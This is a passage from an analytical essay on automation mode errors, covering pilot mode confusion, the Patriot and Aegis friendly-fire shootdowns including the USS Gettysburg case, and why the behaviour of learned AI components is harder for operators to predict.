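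The answers about causes are harder still to interpret. De Boer and Dekker counted "system malfunction" as a sign that the pilot had misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft equipment seldom breaks. This is plausible for many of the cases, but the survey did not check it, and the Turkish Airlines altimeter was faulty. They also reported over-trust as 12% by dividing its 38 mentions by all 315 answers, but it is 21% of the 180 surprises pilots described. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of surprises, since 63% of 315 would be about 198, more than the total number of surprises. If the 19% they gave for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed over-trust slightly more often than their own lack of knowledge.

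Accident investigators found that pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents in the 2013 review, and that relying on automation had reduced pilots' awareness of the situation in more than half. These figures favor the attention model, but they are subject to hindsight bias, because an investigator who knows how a flight ended can easily see which instrument the crew should have been watching.

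The eye-tracking experiments are better evidence than either, and they support part of each model. Pilots failed to look at many mode changes. But nine pilots looked at VNAV ALT and did not act on it, and more vigilance would not have helped them if they didn't know what it meant. De Boer and Dekker accept that both models are compatible with pilots looking at an indication without taking it in.

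It is also hard to say when not looking counts as a lapse. A pilot who has just selected a mode has good reason to expect it to appear, and other instruments need attention too. In one study that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, some pilots went more than 30 seconds without looking at a basic instrument, with no overall effect on their performance. Until there is a standard for how often a pilot should check the mode display, whether a missed change is called inattention depends mostly on whether it turned out to matter. The sense-making model therefore seems the better starting point, though it shouldn't be used to explain away cases like Asiana, where checking the airspeed would have been enough.

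### Do better displays help?

A 1996 FAA report identified poor awareness of autopilot modes as an important weakness and attributed it partly to mode displays that did not stand out. Manufacturers then changed some new aircraft to show selected modes or targets only on the main flight display, so that pilots would look there instead of at the panel where they had selected them. Some airlines told pilots to call out every mode change. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group judged in 2013 that such measures had been "only partially successful". Several airlines thought they had concentrated so much on the names of modes that crews were paying too little attention to the aircraft's path. For the longer term, the group recommended fewer and simpler modes and better feedback when they change.

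Part of the trouble is that pilots have to decode mode labels. To tell whether the automation is controlling the airspeed on a Boeing 777, a pilot may have to read the autothrottle mode, then the pitch mode, and then check that the autopilot is on. One redesign puts a green border around each value the automation is controlling. If there is no border around the airspeed, the pilot has to control it. In HOLD with the autopilot off, the Asiana captain would have seen the border around the airspeed disappear.

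Twenty people, 12 of them qualified pilots, compared this display with the standard one in a simulator. They took shorter glances at the new display and rated their workload as lower, but the published results do not show that they detected more mode changes or understood them better. The participants were told to call out mode changes, which made them more alert to the display than a normal crew would be. Professional pilots liked the idea of the borders but strongly opposed having a voice announce the modes.

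In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) proposed a separate "interpreter" display that airlines could add to existing aircraft. It uses simple graphics to show what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. In the VNAV ALT case, the display could show the aircraft continuing level past the planned descent point, so a pilot would not have to know what the label meant. Mumaw reported only initial evaluation work, which is not enough to tell whether pilots would catch more errors with the display.

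The separate display was a "plan B" because manufacturers had not adopted earlier redesigns. According to Mumaw, a handful of these had reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but the displays on the newest airliners had changed little. Mumaw blamed cost. A new display can make certification riskier and training more expensive, and may prevent pilots from flying old and new versions of an aircraft on the same qualification. An add-on display avoids some of these problems but gives pilots one more thing to look at.

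*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives 14 guidelines for systems that share work with people, in cockpits or elsewhere. One is to show current data alongside past values and expected future ones, so that people can see when events depart from the forecast. Another is to arrange data so that an unexpected event looks different from an expected one, even before anyone knows what it is. Both would address the problem of the nine pilots who saw nothing wrong with VNAV ALT.

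Jalaeian and colleagues based the guidelines on 120 articles and revised them twice after practitioners had tried them. In the second round, 13 practitioners each used them to rate two technologies. This tested whether designers could apply the guidelines, but not whether operators detect more problems with the resulting displays. Researchers could test that by repeating the 747-400 experiment with a new display and seeing whether more than four pilots in 20 correct the mode before the descent.

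## Engagement modes in air defense

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defense missile system, has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it launches a missile only if the crew authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it launches unless the crew stops it. Doing nothing therefore has opposite results in the two modes, and a crew that confuses them may have only seconds to notice the mistake.

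A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The computer keeps a record, called a track, of the estimated position, type and identity of each object the radar detects. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, describes a two-person team in the control station. An officer identifies the tracks and decides whether to fire, and an assistant launches the missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

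John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) explained in *Patriot Wars* that semi-automatic mode gives the crew more computer support than older systems did but leaves the main decisions to them. In automatic mode, the crew can halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight but has few other ways to influence what the computer does.

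An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during an attack would have been hostile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles may all be present, so it is more likely to hit the wrong target using the same logic. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

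That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. By Bertuccelli's rough timings, a short-range Iraqi missile was in the air for three to four minutes, and the crew needed 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 to verify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the data, or 50 to 100 seconds in all. One missile might therefore leave time for a human decision, but several arriving together might not. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in automatic mode.

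### The Tornado

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. The rules at the time allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defense.

Patriot crews can also check a track with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defense think tank, the Royal Air Force's investigators found problems with IFF, the criteria Patriot used to recognize anti-radiation missiles, and the rules for opening fire. They also criticized the crew's training as unrealistic. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace. No one expected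 anti-radiation missiles in that area, so pausing might have given the crew time to identify the Tornado correctly.

It is unclear which engagement mode the battery was in. According to Bertuccelli's slides, people believed the 2003 shootdowns happened in automatic mode, and Hawley's account implies the same. The suggestion that the crew should have paused fits either mode. In semi-automatic mode, pausing would have meant holding back the order to fire, while in automatic mode the crew would have had to step in to prevent the launch.

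The error these accounts describe was a misclassified track, which the crew did not correct. Nothing in them suggests that the crew was mistaken about the mode, and a crew that knew which mode it was in could have made the same mistake.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar, but no one was hurt.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

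After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check of each target before launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby. Patriot could still classify a track and select it for engagement, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley dates this practice to the period between the two shootdowns. His earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says it became standard in some units after both. The two accounts are compatible if commanders introduced the practice after the first shootdown and more units adopted it after the second.

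On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who controlled the batteries' fire, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

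The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

| Point in the sequence | Engagement mode | Launcher status | Track type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false track appears | Automatic | Standby | None | No launch |
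| The false track appears | Automatic | Standby | Ballistic missile (false) | No launch |
| A battery carries out the order | Automatic | Ready | Ballistic missile (false) | Patriot fires |
| The same order in semi-automatic mode | Semi-automatic | Ready | Ballistic missile (false) | Patriot waits for the crew |

The last row shows the result the director was counting on, which did not happen. In automatic mode, a launch required both a ready launcher and a track that the computer had classified as a threat. Whichever came second set off the launch. If the launchers had already been ready, the false track would have triggered it. Because they were on standby, the order to ready them triggered it instead. Similarly, on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, selecting vertical speed met the last condition for the autothrottle's landing mode.

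This was a mode error. Bringing the launchers to ready would have been a sensible precaution in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant for the order. If the director forgot under pressure, the error resembled that of the 737 pilots who knew how the autothrottle worked but did not think of it when they had to abandon a takeoff. A clear mode display at battalion headquarters would have helped more if the director did not know the batteries were in automatic mode.

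As on the USS John S. McCain, more than one person also contributed to the error. The director gave the order, but other soldiers carried it out at the batteries, and the mode of each battery determined what the order did. Someone at a battery may have realized that the order would cause a launch and assumed the director wanted one.

The standby practice had made such a mistake easier. Commanders were using launcher status as a safety catch, so an order to bring a launcher to ready now also gave permission to fire if there was already a target, even though its wording mentioned only preparing the launcher.

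### The reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for failing to stop the engagement, not for the order that had caused the error. According to Hawley, the board found there had been enough evidence to call off the engagement after the missile was in the air.

Hawley considered this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The board knew that the missile had hit an F/A-18, whereas the people on duty had a track that their equipment had classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley doubted that the launch crew knew for certain at the time what it had hit. He argued that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, in units whose commanders expected them to trust the system.

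The inquiry reports are classified, so outsiders cannot check what was on the director's screen, and the board may have had good grounds for its finding. But its argument depends on how much time the director had and whether the evidence was visible during those seconds. It is not enough that the evidence existed somewhere in the system, since the nine pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" had the evidence in front of them and still did nothing.

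Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about using Patriot in automatic mode, and the shootdowns appeared to prove him right. He agreed with most of the board's conclusions, including its severe criticism of training. His objection to the reprimand still seems sound based on public information. The director gave an ambiguous order under an improvised procedure, and punishing the director would not have made that procedure safer.

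### What the crews had learned

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had reached a point where such shootdowns were likely. Hawley (2007) reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

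The team found that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. In 2003 it classified the Tornado as a missile, and in the second case it classified interference as a missile.

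Crews trained largely by drilling fixed routines until they could do them quickly, and the Army certified them on that basis. Hawley quotes a description of the unit culture as one of "trusting the system without question". The board of inquiry concluded that crews with such limited training should not be operating such a lethal weapon. After the 1991 war, the Army had also shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews, including in key posts at batteries and battalion headquarters.

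Much like the "recipes" that Sarter and Woods found in airline courses, these drills prepared crews for expected situations but gave them little practice in questioning the computer. Vane described the Patriot crew's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Patriot crews may be worse off than pilots in one respect, because an airline pilot uses the autopilot on every flight, while a Patriot crew can go through a whole deployment without a real engagement.

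Hawley's team attributed the shootdowns partly to "automation misuse", its term for over-trust. This describes the Tornado case well if the crew simply accepted the computer's classification, but it only partly explains the second case. The director seems to have given the order to keep the final decision with a human, and the mistake was not knowing or not remembering what the order would do. A crew with little trust in Patriot's classifications could still have made that mistake.

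Of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war, nine hit ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Hawley called that rate unacceptable, although 11 cases are too few to estimate a long-run rate. If the engagements were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. The 18% figure also excludes friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries safely, so it does not measure the risk to any one flight.

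In response to the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that war, so the absence of further accidents is not evidence that crews had come to understand the system better.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal, it has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby but without the drawbacks, because the crew must explicitly consent to each engagement. This separates preparing a launcher from permitting it to fire, so an order like the one of April 2 should no longer launch a missile by itself, provided that Weapon Safe is on and everyone knows it is.

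Training changed more slowly. The Army added scenarios resembling the 2003 shootdowns and taught crews how to question a track's classification. Hawley's team tested a course with expert instructors and difficult practice cases, and reported good results with soldiers from an operational unit. The Army made more training equipment available but did little to reorganize its courses on that model. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. He also complained that soldiers did not stay in the job long enough to become proficient, which would limit the benefit of even a good course.

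### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radars, computers and weapons, has several levels of automation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes them in *Army of None* (2018). In manual operation, sailors direct each engagement against a radar track. They can also activate rules, called doctrine statements, that set how Aegis treats tracks with particular characteristics. In the semi-automatic setting, Aegis works out how to engage a track, but a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but still requires a human action before launch. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that matches the rule unless someone intervenes. A separate switch can block all firing.

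A Patriot operator needs to know whether the battery is in automatic mode, while an Aegis operator needs to know which rules are active and which tracks they cover, because an automatic rule may apply to one kind of threat but not another. These rules give the captain finer control than Patriot's two modes do, but the crew has more to remember. The two best-known accidental shootdowns by Aegis ships, however, happened because crews misidentified an aircraft, and in each case the captain made the decision to fire.

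On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The captain believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from recorded data that the airliner had been climbing throughout and sending a civilian IFF code inside a commercial air route.

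One source of confusion was that the operator's IFF equipment accepted replies only from a chosen area, which did not move with the aircraft. The operator selected the airliner soon after it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, and left the query aimed at that area for about 90 seconds, long enough for an aircraft at 300 knots to travel 7.5 nautical miles. Fogarty's investigators thought the operator might have received a military code from another aircraft at the airfield and mistaken it for the airliner's reply.

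The other hidden change was in the track number. Vincennes had labeled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had labeled it 4131. When the ships' computers matched the two tracks, the label on Vincennes changed to 4131. According to later analyses, the network then gave 4474 to a distant American military aircraft that was descending. Someone on Vincennes who asked what 4474 was doing could therefore get accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

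Both states had the same effect as a mode, although neither was an engagement mode. The same IFF query could return a reply from the airliner or from an aircraft on the ground, depending on where the operator had aimed it. A question about track 4474 referred to one aircraft before the change and a different one afterwards. An operator who did not know the current state had no reason to distrust the answer.

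Fogarty's investigators emphasized stress more. They suggested that once crew members heard that the aircraft was an F-14, they unconsciously distorted other information to fit. This may account for the crew's repeated reports that the aircraft was descending, which a single question about the old track number does not easily explain. But the explanations support each other, because a false military reply would have given the crew a reason to expect an attack, and a descending altitude from the wrong aircraft would have seemed to confirm it.

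### A failed IFF on the USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

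Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the strike group. It had already shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for more cruise missiles.

The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. It describes how the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for some time. The equipment sometimes showed old information or did not match a reply with the right track. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was out of action. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch had taken over while the jets were returning, and that no one had told the new watch about the fault.

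Other sources of information had also become less reliable. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been out from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew labeled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators attributed the error partly to a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

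Some invented numbers show how much that belief matters. Suppose that ten friendly aircraft approach the ship for every enemy missile, that a friendly aircraft fails to answer a working IFF query 2% of the time, and that a missile never answers. Among objects that do not answer, the proportion that are missiles is

1 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.02) ≈ 83%.

If IFF is broken, nobody answers and the proportion is

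1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%.

In both cases, the operator sees a track without a friendly reply. If there were even a 10% chance that the equipment was broken, a friendly aircraft would fail to answer about 12% of the time, and the proportion of missiles among tracks that don't reply would fall to about 46%. Sailors who had known about the intermittent fault should have given the missing reply very little weight.

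This was a hidden fault, with no sign of an engagement-mode error. The published accounts do not give the Aegis setting, but they describe the launch as the captain's decision. Even if the captain had known exactly which setting was active, he would still have fired at what he thought was a cruise missile. He needed a warning that IFF had failed or a reliable report from the previous watch. In the 2003 F/A-18 case, by contrast, knowing the engagement mode should have been enough to prevent the order.

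Hidden faults also count as automation surprises because they leave people with a false belief about what the equipment is doing. The Turkish Airlines crew knew that its altimeter was faulty, but not that the autothrottle was using it. The watch on Gettysburg did not even know that there was a fault.

Investigators nevertheless found the captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes their report as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". Several signs had indicated that the jets were friendly. The investigators thought the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and his crew's proficiency beforehand. But they recognized that he had little grasp of the situation by the time he made the decision,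 that his team had been unable to help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shot.

As with the 2003 reprimand, it is fair to ask how much of the available information had reached the person responsible. The redactions make it impossible to judge exactly what the captain had heard, but the case against him is stronger than the case against the tactical director. IFF had been failing for some time before that night, so the captain had more than a few seconds to find out and make sure that each watch knew. A captain is also responsible for how well the ship's crew passes on such information.

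The people who might have stopped the firing were slow to understand what was happening. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain, who was supervising the watch, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order would probably not have saved the first jet. It might have spared the second a near miss, and it would have been useful if the crew had gone on to fire at the third.

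The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group as contributing causes, and does not mention IFF. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so unfamiliarity is a plausible cause. But a senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was present across the fleet, and the Navy said it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident. Better teamwork might have led someone to challenge the shot, but crews on other ships with the same IFF problem could still have drawn the same conclusion from a missing reply.

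### Friendly fire in 2026

Two more incidents occurred in 2026, during the American war with Iran. In the first, friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of March 2, local time. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses and said the cause was under investigation.

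"Air defenses" could mean a missile battery or a fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with the early findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have been responsible for the incident. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* noted that neither the U.S. nor the Kuwaiti military had confirmed which weapon was used. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three F-15Es as lost to friendly fire without giving a cause.

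People drew lessons despite the uncertainty. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* considered whether a Patriot battery was involved, although a service member told the magazine that an F-15 looks quite different on sensors from the ballistic missiles Patriot is meant to stop. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, Patriot's engagement modes played no part in the losses.

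The magazine also asked whether the IFF on all three jets could have failed, or whether the problem was on the receiving end. Three independent failures are very unlikely, since even if each jet had a 2% chance of failing to answer, the chance that all three would fail is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. A shared cause is more plausible. The jets may have had the wrong codes, the equipment sending the query may have been faulty, or whoever fired may not have sent a query. Each would require a different remedy, and none is necessarily an engagement-mode error.

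The second incident was on December 4, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later the US military said its preliminary finding was that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft was responsible (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). An unnamed official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). But Slayton wrote that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly (2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

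The Pentagon announced on the same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting." The new term therefore does not identify what went wrong in this case, since it could cover a pilot who misidentified the F-16, a missile whose seeker found the wrong aircraft, as happened with Patriot in 2003, or a mode error in the cockpit.

Like the Gettysburg shootdown, both incidents happened while forces were defending against drones and missiles. They show that modern forces still shoot down friendly aircraft in those conditions, but not that such accidents are becoming more common, because no one has published how many friendly flights passed safely through the same airspace. To tell whether either was a mode error, readers would need investigators to publish who or what authorized the shot, which mode the weapon was in, whether IFF was working, and what the operator believed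 about each.

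## Why learned behavior is harder to predict

The Patriot order of April 2, 2003, surprised the person who gave it, but its effect can be described in one row of a table. If engineers had trained the part of the system that labels tracks on recorded radar data, they could still write that row, but they could not write one specifying which radar returns would get the label.

The case for thinking that this makes a system harder to predict has five steps:

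1. A rule-based system has a finite list of modes and triggers, which people can print, teach and check.
2. A learned component has no such list, so operators have to find out from experience where it goes wrong.
3. Its mistakes may depend on features that people do not see, and a small change in the input may be enough to cause one.
4. When conditions differ from those in training, its behavior can change while every mode display stays the same.
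5. A good record in past conditions is therefore weak evidence about new ones.

The work of Javaux and Rushby supports the first step, although Javaux needed several sources to complete the list for four modes. The second step is almost true by definition. The other steps describe things that can happen, but any estimate of how often they happen in a particular camera or radar is an assumption until someone measures it.

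### Sixty transitions and a million combinations

As an illustration, take an autopilot with 12 modes and five triggers that can end each one. A trainee has to learn

12 × 5 = 60 transitions,

which would fit on a stack of flash cards. Now take a learned component whose input consists of 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark or whether the road is wet. The number of possible inputs is

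2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Twenty features that can each be present or absent form about a million combinations. An operator who saw a new combination every minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to see them all. A camera image has far more than 20 features.

The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because an autopilot that checks 20 yes-or-no conditions can also encounter more than a million combinations. Pilots can still predict its behavior because one short rule, like the one for the 737's altitude hold button, covers many of them. Predictability depends on whether the system has a short, accurate description in terms the operator can use. Engineers could print a learned component's stored numbers, but nobody could use the printout to predict whether the component will recognize a particular truck.

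*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) contrasts machine-learning models with deterministic software, and points out that nobody can test such models in all conditions or easily reason about their correctness. But many trained networks are also deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and nobody tests an airliner's software in every condition either. The two kinds of system differ more in how easily engineers can reason about them. With written rules, an engineer can work out what will happen in a situation that no one has tried, as Rushby's program did for the MD-88 in a quarter of a second.

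In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) wrote that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less able people are to understand it. Even its developers often don't know which features of a situation it uses. Users have to build their mental models of it from experience and often get them wrong. The article, a review that extends Bainbridge's argument about automation, gives good reasons to expect this difficulty but does not measure whether it grows as systems become more capable.

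### The error boundary

An operator who cannot learn a component's rules may still learn when to rely on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) frames the operator's question as "When does the AI err?" The answer is the component's error boundary, which separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong.

If *h*(*x*) is the component's output for input *x*, and *y*(*x*) is the correct answer, the component errs wherever

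*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*).

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the operator's mental model as a function, *m*(*x*), that is true for inputs the operator trusts the component to get right and false for the rest. When the mental model is wrong, the operator may trust a wrong answer, or may override a right one and waste effort or introduce a new mistake.

How hard the boundary is to learn depends partly on how simple it is to describe, which Bansal and colleagues call parsimony. Suppose an operator already knows that the component with 20 features errs whenever two of them have particular values, for example when it is dark and the road is wet. There are 190 pairs of features and four combinations of values for each pair, so 760 boundaries are possible. Each trial shows only whether the component was right or wrong, so nine trials can distinguish at most 2⁹ =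 512 possibilities and ten at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The operator therefore needs at least ten trials to be sure of identifying the boundary, and in practice would need more. If the boundary follows no pattern at all, each trial reveals nothing about any other combination, and learning the boundary would again take nine years.

Bansal and colleagues also considered stochasticity, or how far the errors look random. A hidden feature can make a regular component look random to its operator. For example, a camera unit might miss trucks on wet nights only when a reflection falls on one part of the image, which happens half the time. The driver cannot see the image, so the unit seems to fail on some wet nights and not others for no reason. The safest policy is to take over on every wet night, although half of those interventions will be unnecessary.

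A component that fails often can be easier to work with than one that fails rarely, if its failures are more predictable. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2019) distinguishes reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability, a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. If one camera unit fails on every wet night and another fails on one trip in 100 with no visible pattern, a driver can avoid all of the first unit's failures by taking over on wet nights but has no similar way to avoid the second's.

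Researchers have good evidence that a learned system's errors can depend on features nobody intended it to use. Endsley pointed to hiring and face-recognition systems that treated people differently by race or gender because of their training data. The ICRC went further and wrote that machines "do not see like humans" and so make mistakes that a person never would. Some mistakes are like this, but many are ordinary, such as missing a dark truck against a dark road, which a tired driver might also do. Nobody can tell from the general argument what share of a given system's errors are ones a person would never make.

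### Small changes

A short calculation shows how a tiny change can flip an output. Suppose a component looks at 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a truck if the total is above zero. Someone now brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. The total rises by

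10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

A picture that scored −0.5, and so was classified as containing no truck, now scores +0.5. No pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range, and a person would probably see no difference.

But those 10,000 changes all pushed the total in the same direction. If each pixel had instead become brighter or darker by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would have canceled out, and the total would typically have moved by

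0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01.

That would flip only a picture that was already extremely close to the line. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but the example shows why an opponent can cause such a flip deliberately much more easily than ordinary noise can. The assumption that small changes often matter in everyday use needs separate evidence for each system.

Written rules, like trained networks, can make a system behave very differently after a small change in input. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the autothrottle could enter its landing mode when the altimeter read 26 feet but not when it read 28. An engineer could look up that threshold and, in principle, teach it to a pilot, but the equivalent threshold in a trained network isn't written down.

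### No change on the display

A mode display can show only the states that its designers defined. If none of the training pictures contained snow, the component has no "snow" state to display, and it will label a snowy road using numbers that engineers fitted to dry ones. The display may still correctly show that automatic steering is active, without indicating that the road is unlike those in the training pictures. By contrast, the Turkish crew's display did show "RETARD", although the crew took it for something else.

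Many current designs lack a warning, but designers could add one. Endsley wanted AI systems to show how well they can perform in current and upcoming situations. Statistical methods can already flag unusual inputs, such as a reading many standard deviations from its average. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) argues that a measure of surprise should capture changes in the inputs and in the system itself, as well as deviations from a fixed model.

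Such a warning is hard to tune, however. In the example with 20 features, 300 trials cover at most 0.03% of the combinations, so almost any later input could be a new combination. A detector that flagged every one would sound constantly, and the operator would soon ignore it. The detector has to pick out the new combinations on which the component is likely to fail, so it also needs some estimate of the error boundary.

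The kinds of input that a learned component gets wrong can also change. Endsley noted that systems that learn in service may change without their users realizing it. Many learned components change only when engineers install a new version, but one new version can be enough to cause problems. Suppose a component gets 10 of 100 kinds of input wrong, and its operator has learned all 10 and handles them personally. A new version gets only five wrong, but three of those are kinds the old version got right. The component now gets half as many kinds of input wrong, but three of them get past the operator, where none did before. Pilots of the 737-300 had a similar problem with different software versions, though they usually found out at once because the computer rejected their entries.

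### Three hundred uneventful trials

Operators and testers who have no list of rules tend to fall back on the record. Suppose a component has worked 300 times in a row. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a component that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the trials. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

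The bound holds only if future conditions resemble past ones. Imagine that the component fails 0.1% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in fog, and that all 300 trials took place in clear weather. It had a 74% chance of passing them all. If a fifth of its later work is in fog, its failure rate will be

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 6%,

six times the bound. The same arithmetic applies to an autopilot, but an engineer who is worried about fog can check whether any of the autopilot's rules depend on visibility.

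Assuming that conditions will stay the same is especially unsafe in war, because the other side is trying to change them. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned that military systems may meet data unlike those used in their development, and will be liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". "Impossible to anticipate" is slightly too strong, since people can often anticipate that fog will cause trouble, even if they can't say which foggy pictures the component will get wrong.

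*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) argues that predictability depends on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system, as well as on the machine itself. It draws on Holland Michel's earlier UNIDIR report on predictability, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). This is a useful correction to talk of "unpredictable AI", because the same camera unit may be predictable to an engineer who has studied its failures on a test track but not to a driver who rented the car that morning.

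### Modes do not disappear

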